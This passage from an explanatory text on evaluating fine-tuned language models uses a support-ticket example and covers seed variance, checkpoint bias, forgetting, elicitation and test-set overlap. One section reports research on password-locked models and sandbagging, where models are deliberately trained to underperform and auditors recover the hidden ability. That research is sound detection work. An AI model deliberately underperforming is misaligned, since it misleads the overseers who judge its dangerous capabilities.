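Two runs with identical settings give different adapters, because a random seed sets the starting numbers in A and the order of the training tickets. The shop now has six adapters trained at the chosen rate. It fixes the template, the settings and the marking rule, runs all six on the 1,000 test tickets, and gets 80.1, 80.6, 80.9, 81.1, 81.4 and 81.9%. The score to report is the average, 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds. The random choice of test tickets adds a standard error of about 1.2 points, which more seeds wouldn't reduce.

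Reporting the 81.9% would repeat the mistake of reporting the best of ten prompts. The shop will deploy only one adapter, which it should choose by validation score or at random, but it should still report the average.

A badly chosen learning rate makes scores vary more between seeds. In the experiments by Alderete and colleagues, the standard deviation of LoRA's score over 15 seeds was 2.0 points at the borrowed rate and 0.65 at the tuned one. Three low-scoring seeds caused most of the larger spread, so running only one of them would have given a score several points below LoRA's average. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, a 2026 study of image models, shows how single runs can lead to a false finding. Its single runs suggested that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only above a certain model size, but this threshold disappeared with three seeds for each set-up.

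### Picking the checkpoint by its test score

Training software can save copies of the adapter, called checkpoints, at intervals. Suppose the engineer saves ten, tests them all on the 1,000 test tickets and reports the best score. Luck inflates that score, as it did for the best of ten prompts. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is about one point, so an accuracy of 81% would be reported as about 82%.

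Alderete and colleagues first searched for LoRA's learning rate on the test set and saw gains of 1.0 to 1.3 points. They then worked out that choosing the best rate on those items could by itself produce a gain of 1.0 point, and moved the search to the validation set. A one-point error matters because differences between methods are often no larger.

The inflation can be far larger on small tests. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2022) examined the common practice of using the same items to decide when to stop training and to report the score. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised the score of a method called prefix tuning by about 10%. *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (2024) still found evaluations that reported the best result from tests run after every epoch.

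Choosing the checkpoint on the validation set removes the bias from the test score, but it may not produce a better model. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied this mainly on models trained for mathematics. More validation data led to better choices, but the study could not show that the chosen checkpoint beat the last one on new problems. The shop can keep the last checkpoint if the learning rate shrinks towards zero over the run. O'Neill and colleagues found that runs at a constant, very high rate ended far worse than their earlier checkpoints.

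### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Early evidence suggested that LoRA reaches lower accuracy than full fine-tuning, which matters if the shop wants to know how well the model could do with these labels. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, both on about 100,000 instructions with answers and on billions of tokens of plain text. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on both kinds of data, and rank 256 matched it only on the instructions.

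Thinking Machines proposed an explanation. It tried ranks from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and tracked the loss during training. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as if they had run out of capacity. On this account, LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the evaluator adapts all the layers, tunes the learning rate, and trains on no more data than the adapter can hold. A few thousand tickets would fit within that limit, but billions of tokens would exceed it.

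Later attempts to reproduce this have mostly agreed, with one important exception. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples and got the same test loss, 1.8457, from full fine-tuning and from LoRA at rank 256. As before, the best learning rate for LoRA was ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, and attention-only adapters did worse. The training curves were noisy, according to the repository's notes.

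The exception is the much larger study by O'Neill and colleagues, which used four datasets from paying customers. In 72 matched comparisons, LoRA never had the lower validation loss, but it typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap narrowed as models got bigger. In a separate experiment on the number of epochs, which measured task performance, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. Full fine-tuning may therefore have a real but tiny advantage in loss that rarely leads to better answers.

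The study by Alderete and colleagues is closest to the shop's task because its models also classified short texts, in this case as safe or unsafe. At the borrowed learning rates, with 15 seeds per method, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. At the tuned rates, full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%, a difference within the margin the researchers had set beforehand for treating the methods as equal.

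They tuned the rate only for an encoder, a kind of model that reads a whole text and outputs a label. The shop's model, like other chat models, is a decoder, which generates text. Their decoders trailed by about 2.7 points with LoRA at the borrowed rate, and nobody has checked whether tuning would have closed that gap too. All of these models had only 400 million weights.

The content of the records made a bigger difference than the method. LoRA's score rose by 4.0 points, to 82.7%, when the decoder also had to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't raise the score. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence the answer at test time and must have helped during training. The shop could try adding reasons to its own records, such as "because the customer wants money back" on billing tickets. Staff wouldn't have to write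 them, since an 8-billion-weight model wrote the reasons in the study.

Two fine-tuning methods with the same score may have changed the model in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the strongest directions in the trained weight matrices, meaning the input patterns that the matrices amplify most. LoRA had added strong directions that the original matrices lacked, called intruder dimensions, and full fine-tuning had not. Weakening these directions after training hardly affected the new task but made the model better at predicting ordinary text again, so the ticket score alone would not reveal the damage.

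### What the model loses elsewhere

To look for it, the shop can run a general benchmark twice with the same prompts, once without the adapter and once with it. Franklin did this after training two small models on 3,000 general instructions. The training was federated, meaning that ten separate participants trained adapters on their own data and a server merged them. The ranges cover three ways of merging:

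| Benchmark | TinyLlama-1.1B before | After | LLaMA-3.2-3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.6% | 55.2–56.2% | 70.6% | 73.6–73.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 27.4% | 24.6–25.2% | 83.2% | 83.6–83.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 44.8% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 53.5–53.9% |

Only the smaller model, TinyLlama, got worse on all three tests. Franklin suggests that it may have been too small to absorb the training without losing something else, but the lower scores may not reflect a real loss of ability. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so the untrained TinyLlama could have scored 62.6% by saying yes nearly every time. Training may have weakened that habit without making the model any worse at reading. On ARC-Easy, the untrained model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The TinyLlama figures also come from one seed and 500 questions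 per test, which puts the standard error at about two points. The best evidence of a real loss is the 2.8-point drop on HellaSwag.

LoRA training can also weaken a model of three billion weights on other tasks. Al-Maamari, Zerhoudi and colleagues (2026), in *The Fellowship of the Query*, used LoRA to teach Granite 4.1 3B to choose the next step in a search for information. Training raised its score on that task from 0.17 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.2% on MMLU, by about ten points on HellaSwag, and by about nine on ARC-Challenge, a harder science test. The researchers had chosen the checkpoint by validation loss on the search task, which doesn't measure performance on anything else. They trained on a narrow set of 13,194 search steps, while Franklin used a broad mix of instructions, and that difference may matter more than the size of the model.

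The evidence that LoRA does less of this damage than full fine-tuning is more mixed than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. In that study, after instruction training on code, LoRA at rank 64 averaged 0.509 on general tests, against 0.414 for full fine-tuning. After mathematics training, LoRA at rank 256 scored only slightly higher than full fine-tuning (0.567 against 0.559). Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgets less, even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues found that models trained with either method lost the ability to follow general instructions at about the same rate, and that longer training made the loss worse. One fully fine-tuned model followed 73% of test instructions after two epochs and 34% after eight.

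A lower MMLU score may not matter if the model only sorts tickets, but it matters if the shop also wants the model to draft replies to customers. Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, the shop can attach the adapter for sorting and detach it for writing, unless it has merged the adapter into the weights to save time.

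## What a fine-tuned score says about the original model

Training the shop's model on 2,000 tickets raised its score from 62% to 81%, or 190 more correct answers out of 1,000 tickets. The shop now knows what the trained model can do, but not how much of that the original model could already do.

The gain has three possible explanations. The model may have learned the answer format. It may have been able to sort these tickets all along, and training got it to do so, which researchers call elicitation. Or it may have learned something new from the labels, such as where this shop files refunds. Each may account for some of the 190 tickets. A better prompt might match any gain from format or elicitation. If the model learned something new from the labels, the shop needs those labels, and a rival model trained on them might do just as well.

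It isn't always clear what counts as an ability the model already had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. By that standard, the shop's original model doesn't know the refund rule, although it can apply the rule once someone states it.

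### Four tests

An evaluator can tell the explanations apart with extra training runs and a second test. This is roughly what to expect:

| Test | Model learned the format | Model already had the ability | Model learned something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the format alone | Most of the gain appears | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Train on more and more examples | Gain arrives within a few examples | Gain arrives within a few examples | Gain usually keeps growing |
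| Train on shuffled labels | Most of the gain survives | Some of it may survive | Gain disappears |
| Run a control benchmark | Gain carries over if the format is the same | Gain carries over | Gain carries over only where the new knowledge applies |

The shop doesn't need to train anything to set an upper limit on how much of the gain came from better formatting. A member of staff has already read the 70 zero-shot replies that the strict rule couldn't parse, and 50 of them named the correct class. That leaves 20 replies that better formatting could still have helped, so it accounts for at most about 20 of the 190 extra tickets. If nobody had read those replies, the shop would have measured the gain from the strict score of 57%. The gain would have been 240 tickets, and up to 70 of them could have come from better formatting.

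If nobody can read the replies, the evaluator can train a second adapter on a different task with the same layout, such as sorting news stories into four classes with a one-word reply. Any improvement that adapter brings on the tickets cannot come from training on tickets. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this kind of control on a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. The model scored poorly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, but the filter might also have removed multiple-choice questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. After fine-tuning on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, the model still scored well below the unfiltered one, so unfamiliarity with the format could not explain the gap.

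To see how the gain grows with the number of examples, the shop trains separate adapters on samples of different sizes. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) did this with saved copies of a model of 3 billion weights. The shop's results, again invented, look like this:

| Training tickets | Refund requests correct (of 120) | Other tickets correct (of 880) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
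| 0 | 30 | 590 | 62.0% |
| 16 | 70 | 595 | 66.5% |
| 64 | 105 | 610 | 71.5% |
| 250 | 113 | 645 | 75.8% |
| 1,000 | 115 | 680 | 79.5% |
| 2,000 | 115 | 695 | 81.0% |

The refund column levels off after about 64 tickets, which would include only seven or eight refund requests. The model must have learned the refund rule from the tickets, because the rule is private to the shop, and a rule that fits in one sentence doesn't take many examples to learn. The curve alone looks like elicitation, but a fast rise is evidence of elicitation only if the examples are too few to teach the ability. For example, one solved problem is too few to teach programming, so a model that programs well after one demonstration was already able to program.

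The model's results on the other tickets improve slowly and are still improving at 2,000 training examples, as we would expect if it were learning many small things, such as product names and staff habits. The shop should draw several samples at each small size, because about one in eight samples of 16 tickets would contain no refund requests.

For the third test, the shop shuffles the 2,000 labels among the tickets and trains again. The layout and the share of each class stay the same, but the labels are no longer related to the tickets. Any gain that remains must come from something other than learning which labels fit which tickets. The test works best with short training runs. In a long run, the model learns that the text doesn't predict the label and, at temperature 0, may give the most common class every time, so a large fall in the score proves little.

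The control benchmark could be another shop's labelled tickets, sorted into the same four classes, with the refund requests left out. If the adapter adds two points there, the model probably gained most of the 105 extra correct non-refund tickets by learning habits peculiar to the first shop. If it adds ten, the model has become better at sorting tickets in general. The test can't show whether the original model already had that skill, because a newly learned skill may also carry over to another shop.

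### Bringing out an ability with a few demonstrations

Researchers can properly measure how well a method elicits an ability only when they know the model has that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues ensured this by training models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much performance returned on code, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU.

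On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on code helped with mathematics.

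Fine-tuning recovered less of the model's performance when the demonstrations were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, many of them wrong, the fine-tuned model did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own best, however many answers it was trained on. Correct demonstrations could also fall short. On the criticism task, the model couldn't imitate the reference answers well and stayed well below its full performance, but it reached full performance when trained on answers from a strong version of the same model.

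They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers and so needs no demonstrations. This recovered most of the performance on code and criticism. It did worse on mathematics, where the weakened model rarely produced a correct solution to reward, and it could not restore the performance of a model that produced random tokens.

In a test similar to the shuffled-label one, Greenblatt and colleagues took models that already imitated a weak model and trained them on a few of that weak model's answers, so they had nothing better to copy. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, but a gain of a point or two after training may come from the training itself, regardless of the labels.

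An ability that researchers have hidden on purpose may be easier to bring out than one a model simply doesn't show. In a small-scale experiment, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that had learned to hide it later. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model made to underperform, but sometimes also raised the scores of honest models.

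*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning brought out knowledge that had not been deliberately hidden. A model had learned facts about a set of subjects but could not tell from examples in the prompt which kind of fact to supply. After fine-tuning on some of the subjects, it could do so even for subjects left out of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning taught it a new way to retrieve facts it had already learned and added no new ones.

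### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Moving from zero-shot to few-shot to fine-tuning may not give a model steadily more help. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in two ways. They either put the training documents in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on them and asked the questions without the documents.

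One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of a film. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, while the training data for a second group included both orders. The test gave a description from the first group and asked for the name. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the right name and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%.

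The model answered nearly every question correctly when the data was in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on the same data. The fine-tuned model did far worse than guessing because it had learned which names tend to follow a description. Those were the names in the second group, and the model favored them regardless of the description.

The gap was smaller on other material:

- On 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the prompt still beat fine-tuning at reversals, but by less.
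- On 69 examples that each called for combining two statements, fine-tuning beat guessing and the prompt did much better.
- On 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, the fine-tuned model managed some reversals, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. The prompt did better overall. Neither did well on categories about which the articles stated only one fact.

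Lampinen and colleagues then improved the fine-tuned results by adding training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set in a prompt and had it write out what followed from each document. After fine-tuning on the original and added text, Gemini did about as well on the celebrity reversals as with the data in its prompt, and it often did better on the invented categories. The added text only spelled out what the original documents implied.

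The closest comparison with a few-shot test used a made-up procedure for transforming formulas, taught through solved examples. With few examples, the model scored higher when they were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number of examples grew, the prompt score hardly changed and the fine-tuned score rose. On some of the other tests, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. So a few-shot score of 68% and a fine-tuned score of 81% don't measure how well the model knows the task on the same scale, because which method scores higher can depend on the question, the number of examples or the size of the model.

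Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models and relied heavily on nonsense words, which made the prompt condition harder. They report the learning rate and number of steps but don't mention LoRA or any other adapter, so the results may not apply directly to the shop's setting.

A later experiment, in *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026), did use LoRA. It gave Qwen3-8B one document per question, in the prompt or through training, on five question-answering benchmarks. These include FinQA, which asks for calculations from company reports, and TechQA, which asks for fixes from technical support notes. Scores run from 0 to 100.

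| Where the document was | Average of five | FinQA | TechQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.9 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| In the prompt | 73.6 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| In a LoRA adapter | 64.5 | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| In all the weights | 59.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 |

The training here already included a similar fix, since the model learned from generated questions and from answers it had written with the document in view. LoRA still scored nine points lower than the prompt on average, though the two scored almost the same on TechQA.

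Two studies from 2026 suggest that the extra training data helps in fewer cases than it first seemed to. In one of them, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of invented facts and added the extra data for only one set. On the other set, the extra data gave no measurable gain over plain fine-tuning. Training the model to reason at length about what it remembered helped on both sets. On the celebrity reversals, plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model got some right by recalling one name after another and checking whether each fitted the description, but it still scored well below the same model with the facts in its prompt.

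Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied why repairs work. They trained a version of Gemma-3 with 4 billion weights on passages with some words masked, so that it had to fill in names as well as descriptions. It then got 45% of the celebrity reversals right, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When training never required it to predict the name, the score fell to zero. The model stored a fact and its reverse about as far apart as unrelated facts. The repair seems to add a second fact without enabling the model to reverse the first.

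Other evidence favours fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from invented languages with strict grammars, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, then checked whether they rated new valid strings as more probable than invalid ones. Fine-tuning generally worked better on the language the models had seen, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. This task is closer to the shop's, in which the model has to learn a pattern from many similar examples and apply it to more of the same. In the reversal tests, the model has to do something the training examples never show. If the shop asked its fine-tuned model to describe the kinds of ticket that go to billing, it might well do worse than the original model with some labelled tickets in its prompt.

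### Training every model before comparing them

Many models have already been trained on tasks before they are evaluated. Developers may mix question-and-answer data into a model's training, or choose the training data by its effect on popular benchmarks. Even a few examples of a task can raise a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the data used to tune two models built on LLaMA for examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna's data had 33, and its RTE score was 10.6% above LLaMA's, averaged over zero-shot and few-shot tests. Alpaca's data had none, and its score was 3.1% above LLaMA's.

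Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It makes comparisons unfair, though they don't consider it cheating because the test items stay out of the training data. They propose giving every model the same large amount of task training before comparing scores.

They tried it on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, none of them instruction-tuned. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

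accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r is the chance score, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. On MMLU it was 7.3 points and on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, 19.1 points.

The researchers then trained all the models for three epochs on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained far more from this training, and the newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which is not statistically significant. To check the method, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the tasks for one epoch, which produced an artificial lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Another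 round of training for all the models cut both leads to 0.6 points.

Another check used two forms of the multiple-choice tests ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear lead when the software scored the text of each answer, but they had a large lead when the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU. The newer models were better at lettered multiple choice, but they did not know more about these questions. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 worked problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format. The older models may therefore have caught up partly by learning what the newer ones already knew. If so, the newer models' lead was a real advantage for anyone who uses them as released.

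*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training a small add-on for each model on each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without this training and about 88% of the time with it (Kendall's τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

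Some of that agreement may come from the choice of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues dropped six that gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training. They also used only models of up to 14 billion weights and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. The learning rates they tried, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, look low for adapters, so some models may have scored lower than they could have.

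*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) criticizes fine-tuned evaluation for depending on a training set. One model can score very differently after training on different collections of reasoning problems, so a comparison between models partly measures how well the training data suits each one. MMLU's own training data is mostly reading comprehension, although the test is about general knowledge. In specialist fields such as medicine, experts would have to label the data at great expense. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that needs no training set. Neither method works for models that outsiders can't train.

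If the shop plans to train whichever model it buys, it should compare the candidates after training, using its own 2,000 tickets. If it will only write prompts, it should compare them using prompts alone, because a model that needs training to catch up with the others would stay behind.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, when deciding whether to release them. In these tests, a score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high. A developer who relies on prompts alone may conclude that a model can't do something when nobody has found the right prompt. Fine-tuning helps address this problem. It is also worth including because anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, and LoRA reduces the computing power they need.

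Those two reasons require different tests. An evaluator who wants to know what a user could get from the model with a clever prompt needs to count the gains from format and elicitation but not the gain from learning. A few good demonstrations suit this test because they can bring out an ability but can hardly teach one. An evaluator who wants to know what someone with the weights could build has to count all three gains, and the result depends on how much data and money that person is assumed to have.

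The quality of the demonstrations matters most where experts are scarce. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyber abilities in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, according to Greenblatt and colleagues. Their results with weak demonstrations make a low score in such a test less reassuring, because the model may have learned to imitate the weaker model. This problem will grow as models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations.

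Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to check whether a safeguard is real. The control in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering had removed knowledge, because training on the test format didn't restore the score. A separate test is needed to find out whether a large enough training set could teach the model the missing biology.

### Why neither a high nor a low score is a ceiling

A model can be capable of a task and still score low after fine-tuning. The learning rate may have been wrong, or the demonstrations too poor or too hard to imitate. The training may also have stored the information in a form that the model can't use on the test. This happened with Gemini, which scored almost nothing on reversals of its training sentences after fine-tuning but got them right when the same sentences were in its prompt. A low score is stronger evidence that the model is incapable when several methods,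 including good prompts, give the same result.

A high score isn't an upper limit either. In the shop's table, going from 1,000 to 2,000 training tickets still added 1.5 points, and more tickets would probably add more. The score might also rise if staff wrote reasons into the training records or let the model reason before answering. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning to elicit an ability doesn't measure what a model could do with tools, with software that lets it work through long tasks, or after a very large training run.

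However, 81% is too high as a measure of the original model. Of the 190 extra tickets, 85 are refund requests, and the original model could not have known the rule for them. Some of the other 105 probably depend on habits that the model could only have learned from the shop's own labels.

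## Finding overlap between fine-tuning data and test data

The shop's LoRA score of 81% shows how well the model will sort next month's tickets only if the 1,000 test tickets are new to it. When the shop split its 3,200 tickets, it put each one in only one set but didn't check for near copies across sets. It now checks, and finds near copies of 200 of the 1,000 test tickets in the training set. Some customers had sent the same message twice, and others had pasted a complaint that circulated during a courier strike.

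### Kinds of overlap

Fine-tuning data can overlap with test data in several ways. The test ticket here is from the earlier prompts: "Tracking says delivered on Monday but there is nothing here. Please refund me."

| Kind of overlap | Training ticket |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Tracking says delivered on Monday but there is nothing here. Please refund me. |
| Near copy | Tracking says delivered on Tuesday but there is nothing here. Please refund me. |
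| Rewording or translation | You claim my parcel came on Monday. It didn't, and I want my money back. |
| Semantic duplicate | Your app says I collected my chair from the shop. I never did. Please return my payment. |
| Shared source | Any news on Monday's parcel? (the same customer, two days later) |

Staff filed the first and last tickets under billing because they belong to the same conversation, though the two hardly resemble each other. If both quote the order number, the model can learn to connect that number with billing. Tickets can also share a source when they come from the same document or template.

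Public datasets contain similar pairs of training and test problems. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that a test problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, while a training problem asks how many are divisible by 11. They also found a GSM8K test problem and a training problem that have the same story about a family's ages but different names and numbers. They left open whether a shared template like this should count as overlap.

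*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) introduced the idea of a semantic duplicate, a training item worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one example, the test item asks for a program that checks whether two lists share an element, and the training item asks for a program that returns all the shared elements.

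A model can also train on the same kind of task as a test without seeing the test questions. Collections of training data often reuse well-known datasets. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, point out that BoolQ, RTE and COPA belong both to FLAN, a collection used for instruction tuning, and to SuperGLUE, a group of tests. A model tuned on FLAN has therefore practised those tasks before it takes SuperGLUE, though it may not have seen any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that such practice can make comparisons between models unfair, but the shop trains its model for exactly this practice.

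It is hard to decide which tickets count as overlap. The chair ticket teaches the refund rule, which is enough to solve every refund ticket, so a strict reading of the definition would leave the shop with almost nothing to train on. It helps to ask whether next month's tickets will resemble the training tickets in the same way. New customers will keep asking for refunds on goods they never received, so the chair ticket is legitimate. The near copy is not legitimate, because new customers will rarely send a message that differs by one word from one in the training file.

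### Splitting by source before anything else

The shop should have grouped its tickets by source before dividing them, because comparing texts would not reveal that "Any news on Monday's parcel?" belongs with the first ticket. To form the groups, the shop would link any two tickets that share a customer, an order number, a conversation or a pasted message. If ticket A links to B and B links to C, all three would form one group. The shop would then assign whole groups at random to the training, validation and test sets until each set was about the right size.

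Splitting individual tickets at random often puts tickets from the same customer in both the training and test sets. If a customer wrote twice and one ticket is in the test set, the other has a 2,000 in 3,199 chance (63%) of being in the training set. If the customer wrote three times, the chance that at least one of the other two tickets is in the training set is 86%.

Links can also join too many tickets. If the shop linked all tickets sent through its web form, most of the inbox would become a single group. Two tickets should be linked only if one could reveal the other's answer. The shop could also split by date, training on older tickets and testing on the newest, which is close to how it will use the model. If a customer wrote both before and after the date, all of their tickets still have to go on one side.

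Program-generated data needs a different comparison, because a program with few facts to combine will repeat the same combinations in stories that look different. *StepGame* (2022) examined bAbI, a collection of tasks in which a model reads a short machine-written story and answers a question. In task 17, 23.2% of the test samples also appeared in the training set. For task 19, the comparison kept only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of those combinations in the test set also appeared in the training set.

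*StepGame* ran a similar check on its own benchmark, comparing the underlying facts before the program added irrelevant sentences and varied the wording. It found an overlap of 1.09%, all of it in questions that needed only one step of reasoning.

### Removing copies

Next, the shop looks for identical texts. It first converts everything to lower case, removes greetings and extra spaces, and replaces names, dates and order numbers with placeholders, so that two copies of a message with different order numbers still match. The opposite error is to count very short tickets as copies, since ten customers may independently write "refund please" and next month's customers will write it too.

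The shop should search for each test ticket inside the training records, not only compare whole records, because a longer record can contain a copy of the ticket. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a test question about when brewers add hops to beer used as a worked example in a training record on another subject.

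When the shop finds a copy, it should normally delete the training ticket and keep the test ticket. Losing a few of 2,000 training tickets has little effect on fine-tuning. Deleting test tickets changes the test, since the tickets people tend to repeat may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Matching word sequences

Exact matching misses a test item if a single word has changed, so the usual next step is to look for long runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test data. OpenAI counted a run of 13 words as overlap for GPT-3 and a run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Weerawardhena and colleagues used runs of eight tokens and flagged a test item if more than half of its tokens matched a passage in the training data.

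The near copy in the table shows how much the threshold matters. The test ticket has 13 words, and the training ticket says Tuesday where the test ticket says Monday. Their longest shared run is eight words, "but there is nothing here please refund me".

- The 13-word rule finds nothing, because the only run of 13 words includes the changed day.
- The 50-character rule finds nothing either. The longest shared run, including the "day" that both words end in, is 48 characters.
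- The eight-word rule finds a match that covers 8 of 13 words, or 62%, and flags the ticket.

Shorter runs catch more copies but also produce more false alarms. Yang and colleagues give two algebra questions from MMLU that are about different things, but this method would match them because both offer the answers "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Comparing finished prompts would be a worse mistake for the shop, because they all begin with "Sort the support ticket into one of four classes" and every training record would match every test ticket. The shop should compare only the tickets.

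No setting of this method finds a proper rewording. Yang and colleagues tested it on pairs of questions, half of them a test question with its rewording and half of them two random questions. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates) and recall R (the share of the duplicates that the method flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect method scores 1, and one that finds no duplicates scores 0. These are the results for two of the subjects they tested:

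| Method | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, in Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings, then a language model as judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

### Searching by similar meaning

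An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, can find many of these rewordings. The standard comparison between two lists u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / (length of u × length of v)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2), the numerator is 4 and each length is √5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower.

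Choosing the score above which two texts count as duplicates is difficult. In the table, Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for both embedding models. They found that no single threshold suits all subjects, because ordinary algebra questions closely resemble each other. A threshold of 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions, while 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded sociology questions.

Their F1 scores are also higher than a real search would give, because half of the test pairs were random. A real search compares each test item with the most similar items in the whole training set, which are much harder to tell from duplicates. Weerawardhena and colleagues ran such a search for GSM8K problems in Tülu 3, a large public collection of fine-tuning data. With a similarity threshold of about 0.75 to 0.8, the embeddings flagged 83% of the problems, but a language model confirmed overlap for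 only 4.4%. Different mathematics problems can look very similar, for example when both are about buying apples. The researchers saw the same effect in computer security, where texts share a specialised vocabulary.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of true duplicates among pairs of programming problems rises with embedding similarity. Almost none of the pairs below 0.35 were duplicates. The share climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A high threshold therefore misses many duplicates and still flags some pairs that aren't duplicates. These figures come from one embedding model and one kind of text, and another model may score the same pairs quite differently.

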